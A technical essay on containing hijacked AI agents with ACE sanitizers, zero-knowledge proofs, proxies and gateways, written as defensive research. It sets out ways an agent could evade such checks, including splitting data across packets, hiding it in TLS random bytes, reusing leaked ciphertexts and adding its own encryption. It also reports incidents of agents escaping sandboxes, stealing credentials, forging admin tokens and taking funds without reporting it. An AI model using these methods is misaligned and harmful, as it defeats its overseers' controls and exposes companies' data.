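They tried the method on five of Microsoft's rules for preventing data loss, which detect American bank account, driving licence, taxpayer, social security and passport numbers. With this and other improvements, the rules needed 242 constraints per byte instead of 1,566. The measured costs, including proof of the decryption where there is one, were:

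| Source | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grubbs and colleagues | one packet, various rules | 3–8 s | 2–5 ms | 128 bytes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 255-byte DNS query, list of 2 million blocked domains | 0.37 s | 40 ms | 30 kB |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100-byte web message, five data-loss rules | 0.21 s | 29 ms | 21 kB |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2,000-byte web message, same rules | 6.4 s | 0.32 s | 49 kB |
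| Gopalakrishna | one 32-bit number lies in a range | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | 0.6 kB |

At these rates, an agent would need about 32 seconds to prove a 10 kB message in 2,000-byte packets, using 10 GB of memory on a 16-core machine. With 100-byte packets, it would need about 21 seconds and far less memory. But the system checks each packet separately, so an agent could split a social security number between two packets and truthfully prove that neither contains one.

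Zhang and colleagues can remove the delay by letting traffic through at once and demanding the proof shortly afterwards. They accept that some forbidden data will get out, but argue that this may be good enough if the operator can stop a large upload early. This doesn't protect a password, which fits in the first packet. *Zero-Knowledge Audit for Internet of Agents* (2025) has a similar limit, since its agents make their proofs only after they finish exchanging messages.

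The bigger difference from ACE is that the middlebox forwards the sender's own ciphertext. Every TLS connection begins with 32 bytes that the client is supposed to choose at random, and a hijacked agent could put an encrypted password there without affecting any proof about the text. Grubbs and colleagues don't try to prevent hidden signals or a second layer of encryption inside the permitted text. They want advanced users to be able to get around the filter, because they consider blocking every way around it censorship. They also assume that the middlebox and the server don't collude. These choices are reasonable for a school network, but a company that wants to contain an agent needs to stop it from getting around the filter.

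An agent could use the proofs with ordinary websites, because the server at the other end needs neither ACE keys nor any information about the proofs. But the proofs are worth the extra computing time only if the checker mustn't read the traffic. A company that is willing to read its own agent's messages can apply the same five rules to the plain text in far less time.

### Proofs in place of data

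Zero-knowledge proofs may be more useful for keeping confidential data out of messages altogether. In Gopalakrishna's main example, one agent has to show another that a client's order is within a $10 million cap. Instead of sending the amount, as it normally would, the agent sends only a proof.

Let v be the amount in cents. The prover picks a random r and publishes a commitment C = g<sup>v</sup>·u<sup>r</sup>, where g and u are public group elements. The random factor u<sup>r</sup> hides v, but the prover can't later claim that C contains a different amount. Anyone can compute g<sup>cap</sup>/C, which is a commitment to cap − v. The prover then shows that v and cap − v both lie between 0 and 2<sup>32</sup> − 1. For an order of $7.35 million, the difference is 265,000,000 cents and the proof succeeds. For $12.5 million, the difference is negative, which this arithmetic represents as a number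 far outside the range, so the proof fails.

Each proof also covers the identities of both agents, the version of the rule, the specific order and a single-use number issued by the checking service. Gopalakrishna tried to reuse valid proofs for other orders and under other versions of the rule, and the service rejected them. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) proposes the same kind of binding between an agent, a specific request, its context and the policy, which could also be used for approval signatures.

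A hijacked agent can't prove a false statement about C, but it might put a false amount into C. To prevent this, Gopalakrishna prefers to have separate software next to the database make the commitment and the proof, so that the agent never handles the amount. This also prevents the agent from hiding a signal in its choice of r. Special hardware could further certify which program made the commitment, but this safeguard has so far passed tests only with a simulated certifier.

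The proof also protects only the routes where the receiver requires one. An agent can bypass the rule if another tool lets it place the same order, or send the same text, without a proof. Gopalakrishna's design therefore refuses any action covered by a rule unless it arrives with a valid proof.

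## Placing the sanitizer between an agent and the outside

To use ACE with an AI agent, a company must first decide which of its programs are senders and which are receivers. The best candidate for the sender is a single session, meaning one run of the agent and all the text it has accumulated. Two sessions of the same model can have read completely different text, so they may need different roles.

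| Party in ACE | In a company with an agent |
|---|---|
| Sender | one session of the agent |
| High-level receivers | customer database, internal mail, cleared staff |
| Lowest-level receiver | the open internet |
| Sanitizer | a server at the end of the session's only network connection |
| Key authority | the company's security team |

The internet gets the lowest role because the company can't control who reads a request once it has left. An internal system should have the level of the least-cleared person who can read it. For example, a ticket system counts as public if anyone can browse its tickets on the company's website.

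This mapping is an inference from the 2016 model, but a few published systems come close to it. *enclawed* (2026) builds the Bell–LaPadula rules into the gateway of an AI assistant, using labels and ordinary software checks. *AgentCrypt* (2025) uses cryptography to protect data that agents exchange, and assumes that an adversary fully controls what the model outputs. Its protection against leaks depends on a trusted wrapper around the model, which does all the encryption and blocks insecure output. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) cites an "ACE", but this is an unrelated architecture for apps built on language models.

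### Closing the other routes

Damgård and colleagues assume that all outgoing communication passes through the sanitizer. Many deployed agents don't meet this assumption. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that both systems under test let agents run arbitrary code and connect to outside networks. A hijacked agent on such a system could bypass the sanitizer by opening its own connection.

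A company can wrongly believe that it has closed every route. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes test machines that had internet access because of a misconfiguration. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that ran the tests knew about it, and the prompt told the models that they had no access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that left an isolated test environment through an internal service for installing software. The agents had permission to use the service, which had its own internet connection.

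Agents that were supposed to work separately also used the same service to leave each other notes. For ACE, this is as serious as an open internet connection. If a secret-level session can write to a shared store and an uncleared session can read it, they have a direct channel that bypasses the sanitizer.

Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, describe a stricter arrangement, which they built for testing coding agents. The agent's environment has at most two ways out:

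- A relay forwards requests to the company that runs the language model. It adds the login credentials itself, so the agent never has them.
- A proxy forwards requests to websites on a list. It rejects a listed name that leads to an internal address or to a different host.

By default, the relay forwards only requests to run the model. Model providers also offer web search and code execution on their own machines, and a search started there would bypass the proxy. Even if an attacker takes over the relay and proxy, firewall rules keep them from reaching private networks. The design looks sound, but the experiment provides little evidence of how well the relay and proxy resist attack, because the attacking agents had instructions to leave them alone.

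A company could put a sanitizer where the proxy is, but not where the relay is, because the model needs readable text. At every step, the session sends the provider much of what it has read, including any secrets. The company therefore has to choose, without help from ACE, between treating the provider as cleared for everything the agent reads and running the model on its own machines.

The sandbox in *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) comes closer to the single exit that ACE needs. A coding agent can only send signed requests to a broker, which decides on each request and carries it out. A sanitizer could occupy the same position, but it can't read the requests, so another component would have to carry them out.

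### The gateway

No ordinary website or mail server has an ACE decryption key, so the company needs a gateway that turns permitted messages back into normal traffic. The gateway holds the decryption key for the public role. A web request would go through these steps:

1. The session encrypts the request with the encryption key for its role.
2. The sanitizer re-randomises the ciphertext and publishes it.
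3. The gateway decrypts it. If the result is a well-formed request, the gateway opens an ordinary connection to the site and sends it. If the result is noise, the gateway discards it.
4. The gateway encrypts the site's answer with the encryption key for the public role and sends it back through the sanitizer.

The gateway sends out whatever it can read, so its decryption keys determine what can leave the organisation. Suppose the organisation wants secret-level agents to use an outside payroll service, so it gives the gateway the decryption key for the secret level. The gateway can then read everything written at that level, and a hijacked session can send a request to any site. A "payroll" role with its own gateway, connected only to the payroll service, would be much safer.

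That still does not control what the service does with the data. Houlamy and colleagues point out that, with their own proxy, permission to reach a domain gives access to the whole service behind it. If the payroll service lets its customers message each other, an attacker can open an account there and receive the salary list in a message.

The gateway in these steps both sends and receives, but it would be better to split those jobs between two programs. The program that handles incoming pages is exposed to hostile content and holds an encryption key for the public level. An attacker who broke into it could send that key to a hijacked secret-level agent in a message the policy allows, because the public level may write to everyone.

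### A support agent, message by message

Consider an agent that answers customers of a broadband company. It reads customer records, writes tickets and searches the web. The records and tickets are secret, and only cleared staff can see them. The company's fraud investigators are top secret. A customer writes that the router shows error 42 and that the bill has doubled. If the session has the secret role from the start, its messages fare as follows:

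| Message | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The session asks the database for the record | secret to secret | arrives |
| The database returns the record | secret to secret | arrives |
| The session writes a ticket | secret to secret | arrives |
| The session reports possible fraud | secret to top secret | arrives |
| The investigators confirm receipt | top secret to secret | noise |
| The session searches the web for "error 42" | secret to public | noise |
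| The session answers the customer | secret to public | noise |

The search fails because the query is itself a write-down, however harmless its text.

The investigators' confirmation fails for a related reason. Almost every tool call has a request and an answer, so it needs both P(i,j) = 1 and P(j,i) = 1. Under the Bell–LaPadula rules, these require i ≥ j and j ≥ i, so i = j. Strictly speaking, no ordinary tool call works between two different levels. A session can still send something upward if it doesn't need a reply. For example, an uncleared session that files a ticket would have to generate a random ticket number itself, because the ticket system can't send one back.

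A support agent has to answer customers, so one repair is to give each customer a role. The session for customer 17 could write to the ticket system and to a gateway that sends email only to the address in that customer's file. A hijacked session could then send the customer's own data only to that customer. The database would have to block this session from reading any other record. A million customers would need a million roles, which is too many for the basic scheme, but the equality scheme of Fuchsbauer and colleagues could handle them.

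Another repair keeps the data away from the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agents write placeholders and that a trusted executor check each one and fill in the real value. An uncleared session could write "Your balance is [balance]" without seeing the balance. The executor reads secrets and writes to the outside, so it needs an exemption from the no-write-down rule. The agent also can't do tasks that require seeing the data, such as explaining why a customer's bill doubled.

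### An uncleared agent that browses

To restore web search, the company can split the work between two sessions. The customer's email arrives at an uncleared session, which searches for "error 42" and sends the email and the pages it found up to a cleared session. The cleared session opens the record and writes the ticket. Every message now goes upward or stays at one level. The email may contain private details such as an account number, so the company would have to remove them first or accept that a hijacked browsing session could leak that one email.

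The split works if the email contains everything the search needs. Otherwise the cleared session would have to send the missing details to the browsing session, which is a write-down.

| Task | Possible under strict no write-down? |
|---|---|
| Look up an error code from the customer's email | yes |
| Read the manual for the router named in the record | only if a browsing session has already sent up the manuals for every model |
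| Ask a courier about a tracking number from the record | no |
| Search again after the record raises a new question | no |

Copying material up in advance covers more cases than one might expect. A company that sells 200 models of router can fetch all 200 manuals every night and let the cleared session search them locally. The method fails when there is too much to fetch, such as the status of every parcel in the country.

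Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, allow a limited write-down instead. In their example, a private agent has a project's files but no network, and a researcher agent has the network but none of the files. The private agent mails the researcher a question, and the researcher mails back a summary. Let S be the private files, E everything the researcher sends out, and Z the public inputs. If the private agent pads everything it writes to the researcher to a total of k bytes, then

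I(S; E | Z) ≤ 8k bits,

where the left side measures how much E reveals about S to someone who already knows Z. The researcher may send gigabytes of requests, but they can't contain more about the files than the k bytes it received. The bound assumes that nothing else passes between the agents, not even through the timing of the mail, and L3M doesn't yet enforce such a budget.

Even with a small k, a lot can get through. A 16-digit card number takes about 53 bits, so a single 64-byte question (512 bits) can hold nine of them. This may be acceptable for a useful research assistant, but it is a deliberate exception to the no-write-down rule. To allow it in ACE, the company would need something like the "release" role with a rule on content.

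Splitting the work also doesn't stop a prompt injection on a web page from reaching the cleared session and hijacking it. ACE would prevent the hijacked session from sending customer records out, but not from closing tickets or granting refunds.

Eisenach and colleagues have a separate pattern for this. A temporary agent with no access to files or the network reads the page and answers one question, and a program turns its reply into "yes", "no" or "unclear". If timing and failures reveal nothing more, the page can pass at most log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits, to the main agent per question. Those three answers are enough for "Does this report describe a fault in the router?" but not for a repair procedure. *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that even with a looser restriction, somebody must compress a large amount of untrusted text into the small part the main agent needs for its next decision.

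### When the agent's level changes

The support session could start uncleared instead of secret, search the web freely, and become secret when it first opens a record. Clark Weissman described a rule of this kind, the high-water mark, in 1969 for a time-sharing computer. The session's level rises to that of the most confidential file opened so far, and it doesn't drop when the user closes that file.

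For agents, the usual unit is the session. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), a session keeps the security properties of everything it has had access to, even after it loses the access, because the text is still in its context. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives the same example as the support agent case, in which a session that has read something confidential may have to lose the right to send data outside. Tallam adds that common policy engines handle this badly because they evaluate each request separately. An ACE sanitizer has the same weakness because it processes each ciphertext separately and can't identify the session that sent it, so a change in the session's level can only take effect through the keys.

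In the small example with three clearance levels, an uncleared session holds α<sub>1</sub> = 7, α<sub>2</sub> = 5 and α<sub>3</sub> = 9. After it opens a record, it should hold only 7 and 5. The key authority can ask it to delete the 9 but cannot check that it did. The keys issued to the session still permit it to write to a public reader, so ACE's no-write guarantee no longer covers that pair.

The authority can instead replace α<sub>3</sub> for everyone else. If the new value is 4, the old 9 works no better than a wrong guess, and the public reader gets noise. But every other sender that may write to public then needs the new value. If 1,000 uncleared sessions are running and 1,000 sessions an hour open their first record, the authority has to deliver about a million keys an hour. It could batch the changes, but sessions would then have to wait for the next batch before opening a record.

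*APPA* (2026), which restricts agents with software labels, explains why the waiting is necessary. A single tool call may both read internal data and send it outside. A check that looks only at what the session has already read will let the call through, so APPA judges the call by the level the session would have afterwards. With ACE, the database would have to hold back the record until the sanitizer had switched to the new α<sub>3</sub>.

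Starting a new session is probably easier. The uncleared session sends its notes up and ends without opening the record. A new session with the secret role, which has never held α<sub>3</sub>, then reads the notes and the record. This fails if the notes contain α<sub>3</sub>, so the approach depends on who keeps the keys.

An agent can return to a lower level only if it loses the context it has built up. Once the ticket is finished, the company can discard the session's context and start an uncleared session. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, a separate issuer creates sessions when an owner starts a task, so an agent can't shed its history by asking for a new session. Sub-agents inherit the history too. The method assumes that the context, memory and caches are actually deleted.

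Long-term memory is the weak point, because many agents keep notes from one session to the next. *Kairos* (2026) requires that any place an agent writes to inherit the labels of everything the agent has read so far. ACE could enforce something similar with keys. If the memory store accepts data only from the sanitizer, a later uncleared session can't read notes from a secret-level session because it doesn't have the decryption key. This seems to be one of the better uses of ACE inside a single company, since it needs no gateway.

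A level that only rises will eventually block something the agent needs to send, such as a search for recall information after the record shows that the customer's router may be subject to a recall. *Agent libOS* (2026) keeps the high-water mark but lets a person approve a single release. The approval covers only the exact content and destination, works once and expires at a deadline. The session stays at its high level afterwards, so a second search needs a second approval.

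### Comparison with an ordinary proxy

An ordinary outbound proxy can enforce the same rule for the support agent much more simply. It identifies the session each request comes from, tracks which sessions have opened a record, and blocks web requests from those sessions.

An ordinary checkpoint doesn't have to trust the agent either. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) treats the agent's process as fully untrusted and puts the checks and the tools in a separate process. To test this, Fokou bypassed the model and submitted harmful tool calls directly, as a completely hijacked agent might. The default configuration blocked 98.9 per cent of 280 attacks with no false alarms. This is a test result rather than a proof like the ones for ACE, and the attacks covered much more than leaks. But the software deals with the same kind of adversary as ACE, and it can evaluate individual actions, which a sanitizer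 can't.

| | Ordinary proxy | ACE sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Has to follow its instructions | yes | yes |
| Has to be on every route out | yes | yes |
| Knows the policy and who writes to whom | yes | no |
| Can read messages | yes, if it decrypts the traffic | not if the sender encrypted them properly |
| Can keep a useful log | yes | only times and lengths |
| Applies a session's new level | at the next request | after a change of keys or session |
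| What a thief could copy from it | messages, policy and list of users | in the basic scheme, secrets for writing to every role; in the pairing schemes of 2017, no secret keys |

Most companies want to inspect what their agents send, so a sanitizer that can't read the traffic is a disadvantage for them. It can't search for card numbers or detect that an agent is behaving strangely. Records of what agents did were essential to investigating both of the 2026 cases, and a log of times and lengths would have been little use. OpenAI traced its incident after a security alert about unusual use of credentials. Anthropic found its three incidents by going through the transcripts of 141,006 test runs, and the two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything.

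Messages are readable again at the gateway, so the company could inspect them there and decide which to send. The gateway would then be an ordinary proxy with a sanitizer in front of it. The sanitizer would still help, because an attacker who broke into the gateway could read only the messages that were leaving anyway, not the internal ones. A company can get much the same benefit by not connecting cleared sessions to the gateway. Eisenach and colleagues do this for software builds by denying network access to any container step that can see private source code and to every later step in the same plan.

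### Where a blind checkpoint is worth having

The case for ACE is stronger when the people who run the checkpoint shouldn't know what passes through it. For example, Damgård and colleagues envisioned outsourcing the sanitizer to a security firm.

A hijacked agent can send the firm the salary list in plain text. The sanitizer would turn the list into noise before publishing it, but the firm would already have received the readable version. If the firm keeps copies of incoming messages, anyone who later breaks into its archive can read the list. The contract should therefore forbid the firm to store unsanitized messages, and the company has to trust the firm to comply.

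The strongest use case is probably a group of organisations that don't fully trust each other. Suppose three hospitals use agents to arrange referrals. Hospital A's agents may write to A's own systems and to a joint referral desk, but not to staff at B or C. Once B has shared a patient's file with A, B cares what A's agents do with it but doesn't control A's machines. An ordinary proxy at A would require B to trust A's administrators, while one at B would let B see all of A's traffic.

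With ACE, the hospitals could use the chain of sanitizers that Damgård and colleagues suggest, in which each hospital runs one. A message from one of A's agents would go through A's sanitizer, then B's, then C's. If A's sanitizer helped a hijacked agent by passing on a forbidden message unchanged, B's would still turn it into noise. No hospital could tell from the properly encrypted messages passing through its sanitizer what the others' agents write, or to whom. Because A's sanitizer comes first for A's agents, a plain-text copy of a patient's file would never reach another hospital as long as that sanitizer worked properly.

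Everyone in this example can have ACE keys, so the hospitals don't need a gateway for the referrals. They would still have to cut off every other connection between their agents and the outside, and agree on an authority to issue the keys. The agents also couldn't browse the web from the same sessions, which may be acceptable for a job as narrow as referrals.

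## When the agent holds or can work out keys

The no-write rule protects a company only while the leaker and the accomplice lack a matching pair of keys. If a hijacked agent looks in a log file and finds an encryption key that matches the accomplice's decryption key, even a perfectly run sanitizer will deliver the agent's messages.

### How agents get hold of credentials

Many agents use skills, which are packages of instructions and code written by other people. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested 17,022 skills from the largest open marketplace. Debugging output accounted for 73.5 per cent of the vulnerabilities found. A skill prints a key to the screen, as programmers often do while testing, and the agent's software copies everything on the screen into the model's context. Attackers could have used 89.6 per cent of the leaked credentials immediately.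 Removing a key from the original skill often doesn't solve the problem, because other people have already copied the skill.

Agents also publish credentials. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) searched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that 101 agents had posted 572 strings that looked like API keys, the passwords programs use to call online services. The search only matched patterns, so some may not have been real keys.

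Other agents have searched for keys. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and posted the credentials where other agents could get them. The incident mainly involved a research model working on hacking tests with reduced safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how often an office assistant would do this.

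Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* describes a case closer to ordinary work, in which a coding agent ran out of test currency while updating a trading program. The agent wrote a script to find accounts whose seed phrases were public, took funds from one and didn't report it. A seed phrase is a list of words from which software computes an account's private key. The currency had no monetary value, but the same method works on accounts with real money.

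An agent can also use credentials that another agent has leaked. OpenAI describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible.

None of these cases involved ACE keys, but an agent with an ACE encryption key would probably keep it in the same files and variables as its other credentials, and leak it in the same ways. The leak might also be harder to notice, because tools that search for leaked credentials often rely on a fixed prefix, such as the "sk-ant" of Anthropic's keys, and α is a large random number without one. A company could make leaked ACE keys easier to find by storing each one with a recognisable label in front of it.

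### What each key is worth to a leaker

Suppose an agent with secret clearance wants to pass the salary list to an intern with public clearance. In the small example with three levels, the agent has α<sub>1</sub> = 7 and α<sub>2</sub> = 5, and the intern has x<sub>3</sub> = 2. The agent might obtain any of these keys:

| Key | What the agent can do with it | Can the intern get the list? |
|---|---|---|
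| its own encryption key | write to secret and top secret | no |
| decryption key for public | read public messages | no |
| decryption key for top secret | read top-secret messages | no |
| encryption key for public | write to everyone | yes |
| the sanitizer's secret (2016 scheme) | write to everyone | yes |
| the master key | read everything and write to everyone | yes |

The agent's own encryption key gives it nothing extra, because the no-write game already lets the adversary have that key.

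A decryption key for a higher level doesn't help the intern, but it causes another leak. With x<sub>1</sub> = 4, the agent can read top-secret reports while its encryption key still belongs to the secret role. If the agent copies text from those reports into a message, ACE will deliver it to everyone with secret clearance. The company meant to forbid this write-down, but the sanitizer can't detect it because the agent is allowed to write to those readers.

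The encryption key for the public level is the most useful one to steal from another sender, because the least trusted roles may write to everyone. An uncleared browsing agent's key therefore needs at least as much protection as a top-secret agent's, even in a company used to protecting its most secret departments best.

In the 2016 scheme by Damgård and colleagues, a sender gets a secret value α and the sanitizer gets −α. If the sender's value for the secret role is 5, then modulo 11 the sanitizer's is −5 = 6, and anyone who finds the 6 can subtract it from 11 to get 5. The sanitizer has such a value for every role, so a thief who copies them can write to everyone but still can't read anything.

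The sanitizer in the 2017 pairing schemes holds no secret, so Fuchsbauer and colleagues conclude that an attacker must actively corrupt it, for instance by changing its software so that it publishes some messages without processing them. This is harder than copying a file and leaves more traces. But the conclusion holds only if nobody else sees the ciphertexts that arrive at the sanitizer, because those can also serve as keys.

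The master key in the 2016 scheme is simply the list of every α and every x. In the general version of the 2017 equality scheme, it has two parts that do different damage:

- A secret value K determines every role's key pair. An agent that has K can recompute all the decryption keys and read everything, including old messages that somebody stored.
- A signing key certifies the senders' keys. An agent that has it can sign a public key that its accomplice made up. The sanitizer accepts messages under that key, and the accomplice can read them without ever having received a key from the company.

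The channel in the second case doesn't appear in the policy. To close it, the authority would have to change its signing key, tell the sanitizer, and issue new encryption keys to every sender.

Agents have already used a stolen signing key in this way, though in a different kind of system. In the incident that OpenAI investigated, agents obtained the key that an internal software service used to sign its administrators' login tokens, and made their own token with it. Days later, agents running a different model found copies of the signing material that the earlier agents had left in a readable store. They decrypted the key and made a new administrator token. They could log in again whenever they wanted, without keeping a hidden program running on the service.

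### One leaked ciphertext can replace a key

Later in 2017, a team of cryptographers showed that a leaker who sees just one unsanitized ciphertext can break the no-write rule without stealing any key.

In their example, Alice may write to Bob and Charlie. Bob is dishonest and may not write to Alice or Charlie. In the basic scheme, the attack goes as follows.

1. Alice encrypts a message m and sends it to the sanitizer, which publishes the sanitized version as usual. Bob also gets a copy of what Alice originally sent.
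2. Bob decrypts the published message with his own key and learns m.
3. In the block meant for Charlie, Bob multiplies the last element, c<sub>3</sub> = m·h<sup>r<sub>2</sub></sup>, by m′/m. It becomes m′·h<sup>r<sub>2</sub></sup>, where m′ is any message Bob likes.
4. Bob sends the changed ciphertext to the sanitizer. It still contains Alice's genuine pass, so the message survives and Charlie reads m′.

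Bob can repeat the last two steps as often as he likes, so a single leak lets him send an unlimited number of forbidden messages.

In the worked example modulo 23, Alice's block for Charlie was (16, 18, 18, 8), with m = 13. To send 4 instead, Bob multiplies the last element by 4/13. Dividing by 13 is the same as multiplying by 16, so 4/13 = 4 × 16 = 64 = 18. The last element becomes 8 × 18 = 6, and Bob submits (16, 18, 18, 6). With the same random choices as before, the sanitizer publishes (12, 12). Charlie computes 12<sup>3</sup> = 3, divides 12 by 3, and gets 4.

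Even if the sanitizer never breaks a rule on purpose, an attacker can break the no-write rule if Bob can read the sanitizer's incoming messages. He could read them in a backup, in a log that someone forgot to protect, or on the network between Alice and the sanitizer. The same team found that the ElGamal-based scheme of Fuchsbauer and colleagues also has this weakness.

The attack doesn't contradict the earlier proofs, because the no-write game of 2016 never covered leaked unsanitized ciphertexts.

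### Computing the sender's key from a ciphertext

Two further consequences follow from the formulas of the basic scheme. They are derivations, not part of the published attack.

Bob can reuse Alice's pass, c<sub>0</sub> and c<sub>1</sub>, without knowing her message. He can also disguise the pass by multiplying c<sub>0</sub> by g<sup>u</sup> and c<sub>1</sub> by h<sup>u</sup> for some number u. With u = 1, the pass (16, 18) becomes (9, 6), which is also valid and shares no number with the original. A sanitizer that compared new ciphertexts with old ones would not detect the reuse.

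A reader who has the decryption key x can go further and recover the secret inside the pass:

c<sub>1</sub> / c<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup> = g<sup>α</sup>h<sup>r<sub>1</sub></sup> / g<sup>r<sub>1</sub>x</sup> = g<sup>α</sup>.

In the last step, the two random factors cancel because h = g<sup>x</sup>. In the example, x = 3 and 16<sup>3</sup> = 2, so the reader gets 18/2 = 9, which is 2<sup>5</sup>. In a group of realistic size, the reader still couldn't work out α, but g<sup>α</sup> is enough to write with.

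Damgård and colleagues remark that a receiver can't write with its decryption key alone, because it never learns α. That is true as long as the receiver sees only what the sanitizer publishes. Once it also sees one unsanitized ciphertext for its own role, it can write to that role, and so can anyone it tells. For example, the intern could compute g<sup>α<sub>3</sub></sup> from a public-level ciphertext and pass it to the agent. The agent could use this value, a single group element of about 33 bytes, until somebody changed the key.

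In practice, g<sup>α</sup> is shorter than a copied pass but otherwise gives a leaker little that the pass doesn't. Because of both, the basic scheme's ciphertexts need the same protection as its keys. A company could encrypt the connection between each sender and the sanitizer, and have the sanitizer delete each incoming message right after processing it.

An agent also sees its own ciphertexts, which matters when a company ends an uncleared session and starts a new one with secret clearance. Every message from the uncleared session contained a pass for the public role. If the notes that the old session sends up include one of those ciphertexts, the new session can reuse the pass and write to the public, even though nobody gave it α<sub>3</sub>.

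### Repairs to the scheme

The team that found the attack also strengthened the definition and built a scheme that meets it. Under the new definition, even an adversary who can see unsanitized ciphertexts from any role must not be able to send anything beyond what those ciphertexts contain.

In the new scheme, an encryption key includes a signing key that the authority has certified. The sender signs each ciphertext and sends a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid signature, because the signature itself would reveal who wrote the message. If Bob changes one element of Alice's ciphertext, her proof no longer verifies, and he can't make another without a signing key.

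Bob could still signal to Charlie by resubmitting Alice's ciphertexts unchanged. If Bob had 256 of her old ciphertexts and Charlie could recognise each one, Bob could send one byte by choosing which to repeat. The sanitizer therefore compares every incoming ciphertext with the earlier ones, ignoring the proofs, and blocks repeats.

This detection must not block honest messages. For example, a saboteur could try to submit a ciphertext that makes a later message from Alice look like a copy. The definition therefore requires that a newly encrypted message practically never counts as a modification of an earlier ciphertext, even one that an adversary with keys prepared.

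The sanitizer now has to keep a record of past ciphertexts, but the record can be small. If it stores a 32-byte fingerprint of each ciphertext, a million messages a day take up about 12 GB a year. If a company runs the sanitizer on several machines, they would have to share the record, or an agent could send the same ciphertext to each machine.

The stronger definition also requires that exactly the readers named in the policy can read a message, and that they all read the same text. Older schemes don't ensure this. Suppose the company gives an auditor the top-secret decryption key to read everything secret-level agents write. In the basic scheme, nothing connects the blocks of a ciphertext, so a hijacked agent can write "routine status update" in the top-secret block, which the auditor reads, and something else in the secret block, which the agent's contact with secret clearance reads. The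 new scheme prevents this by making the sender prove that it encrypted one message under a complete set of keys that the authority signed together.

The new scheme also protects secrecy against an agent that alters messages. With ElGamal ciphertexts, an agent could intercept a message it can't read, alter it, send it on, and learn something from how the recipient's software reacts. The new scheme encrypts each message under two keys and includes a proof that both ciphertexts contain the same message, so the sanitizer rejects an altered version.

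These repairs seem worth having for agents, since an agent may well see other programs' traffic. But they require more computation for every message, and the paper that proposed them gives no running times. It lists more efficient schemes as future work and leaves open whether its definition covers every realistic attack.

### Encryption the agent adds itself

An agent can also encrypt text before putting it into a permitted message. This requires no ACE key, so keeping those keys from the agent doesn't prevent it. An attacker can include a public key in the prompt injection that hijacks the agent. The agent then encrypts the salary list with ordinary software, or with a short program it writes itself, and sends the result through ACE like any other text.

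The extra layer doesn't let the agent reach anyone new. If the agent has secret clearance, the intern still gets noise. The layer helps the agent by hiding the message's content from permitted readers, such as the auditor. A colleague might accidentally carry the list out of the building by forwarding an attachment they can't open. In the new scheme, the auditor at least receives the same unreadable text as everyone else, and so has good reason to ask about it.

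Agents have encrypted data this way without being told how. OpenAI reports that in the Hugging Face incident, an agent encrypted a 16 MB private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset.

The company could permit only messages from an approved list, which would leave the agent almost no room to add another layer of encryption. Forbidding text that looks random would be less effective, because an agent can disguise encrypted data as ordinary words.

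### Keeping the keys away from the agent

Since an agent may leak any key it can read, the company should try to let the agent use its encryption key without seeing it. Other systems already do this for API keys. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a vault that stores an agent's credentials. The agent names the service it wants to use, and software outside its reach adds the credential to the request.

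The vault behaved as intended in 16 checks. A request to GitHub succeeded, and the tests found no password in the program's variables, in 12 usual file locations or in the request as the agent's code prepared it. The vault also did not attach the password to requests to other sites. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the authors work for the company that makes the vault and didn't test redirects or a hostile destination.

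They acknowledge that an agent without the password can still ask for anything the password permits. On their scale, where 25 is the worst score, the vault reduces the risk from a password pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the risk from a password with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are their judgements, not measurements, but the difference between the two reductions makes sense because the vault keeps the password secret, and a hijacked agent often needs only to use it.

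The same is true of each way to protect ACE keys:

| Protection | What it prevents | What an agent with access can still do |
|---|---|---|
| encrypting service | copying the encryption key | send any text to every reader its role permits |
| decrypting service | copying the decryption key | read everything its role may read |
| secure hardware | copying a key even after taking over the computer | ask the hardware to use the key |
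| several sanitizers | writing to everyone after one sanitizer's secret leaks | send permitted messages, or forbidden ones with a stolen sender's key |
| short-lived keys | using a stolen key for months | send as much as it can before the key expires |

**An encrypting service** would take plain text from the agent, encrypt it and pass it to the sanitizer. It could also handle an agent whose level rises during a session. When the agent opens a secret file, the service stops using α<sub>3</sub> for that session, and nobody has to replace the key for a thousand other sessions. But the service has to track each session's level and can read everything the sessions write. It does much of an ordinary guard's work, although an outside firm that runs the sanitizer would still learn nothing from the traffic.

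With the basic scheme, the service must not give the ciphertext back to the agent, because the agent could keep the pass and reuse it after its level has changed, as shown above. The service must also choose the random exponents itself, because an agent that knew r<sub>1</sub> could divide c<sub>1</sub> by h<sup>r<sub>1</sub></sup> and get g<sup>α</sup>. Returning the ciphertext is safer with the repaired 2017 scheme, since seeing a ciphertext doesn't let anyone write a new one.

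The service must also identify the calling session with certainty. If a secret-level agent can pass itself off as an uncleared one, the service will write to the public on its behalf. OpenAI's agents did something comparable with an internal software service. Many test environments shared one login for it, and a flaw in how it renewed logins let agents exchange theirs for an administrator's.

Mistakes in the settings matter too. Kenney and colleagues found that their vault put one password in the wrong part of the request, so the website refused it, which was inconvenient but safe. An encrypting service with the wrong role in its settings could fail dangerously, because a secret-level agent assigned the public role can write to everyone.

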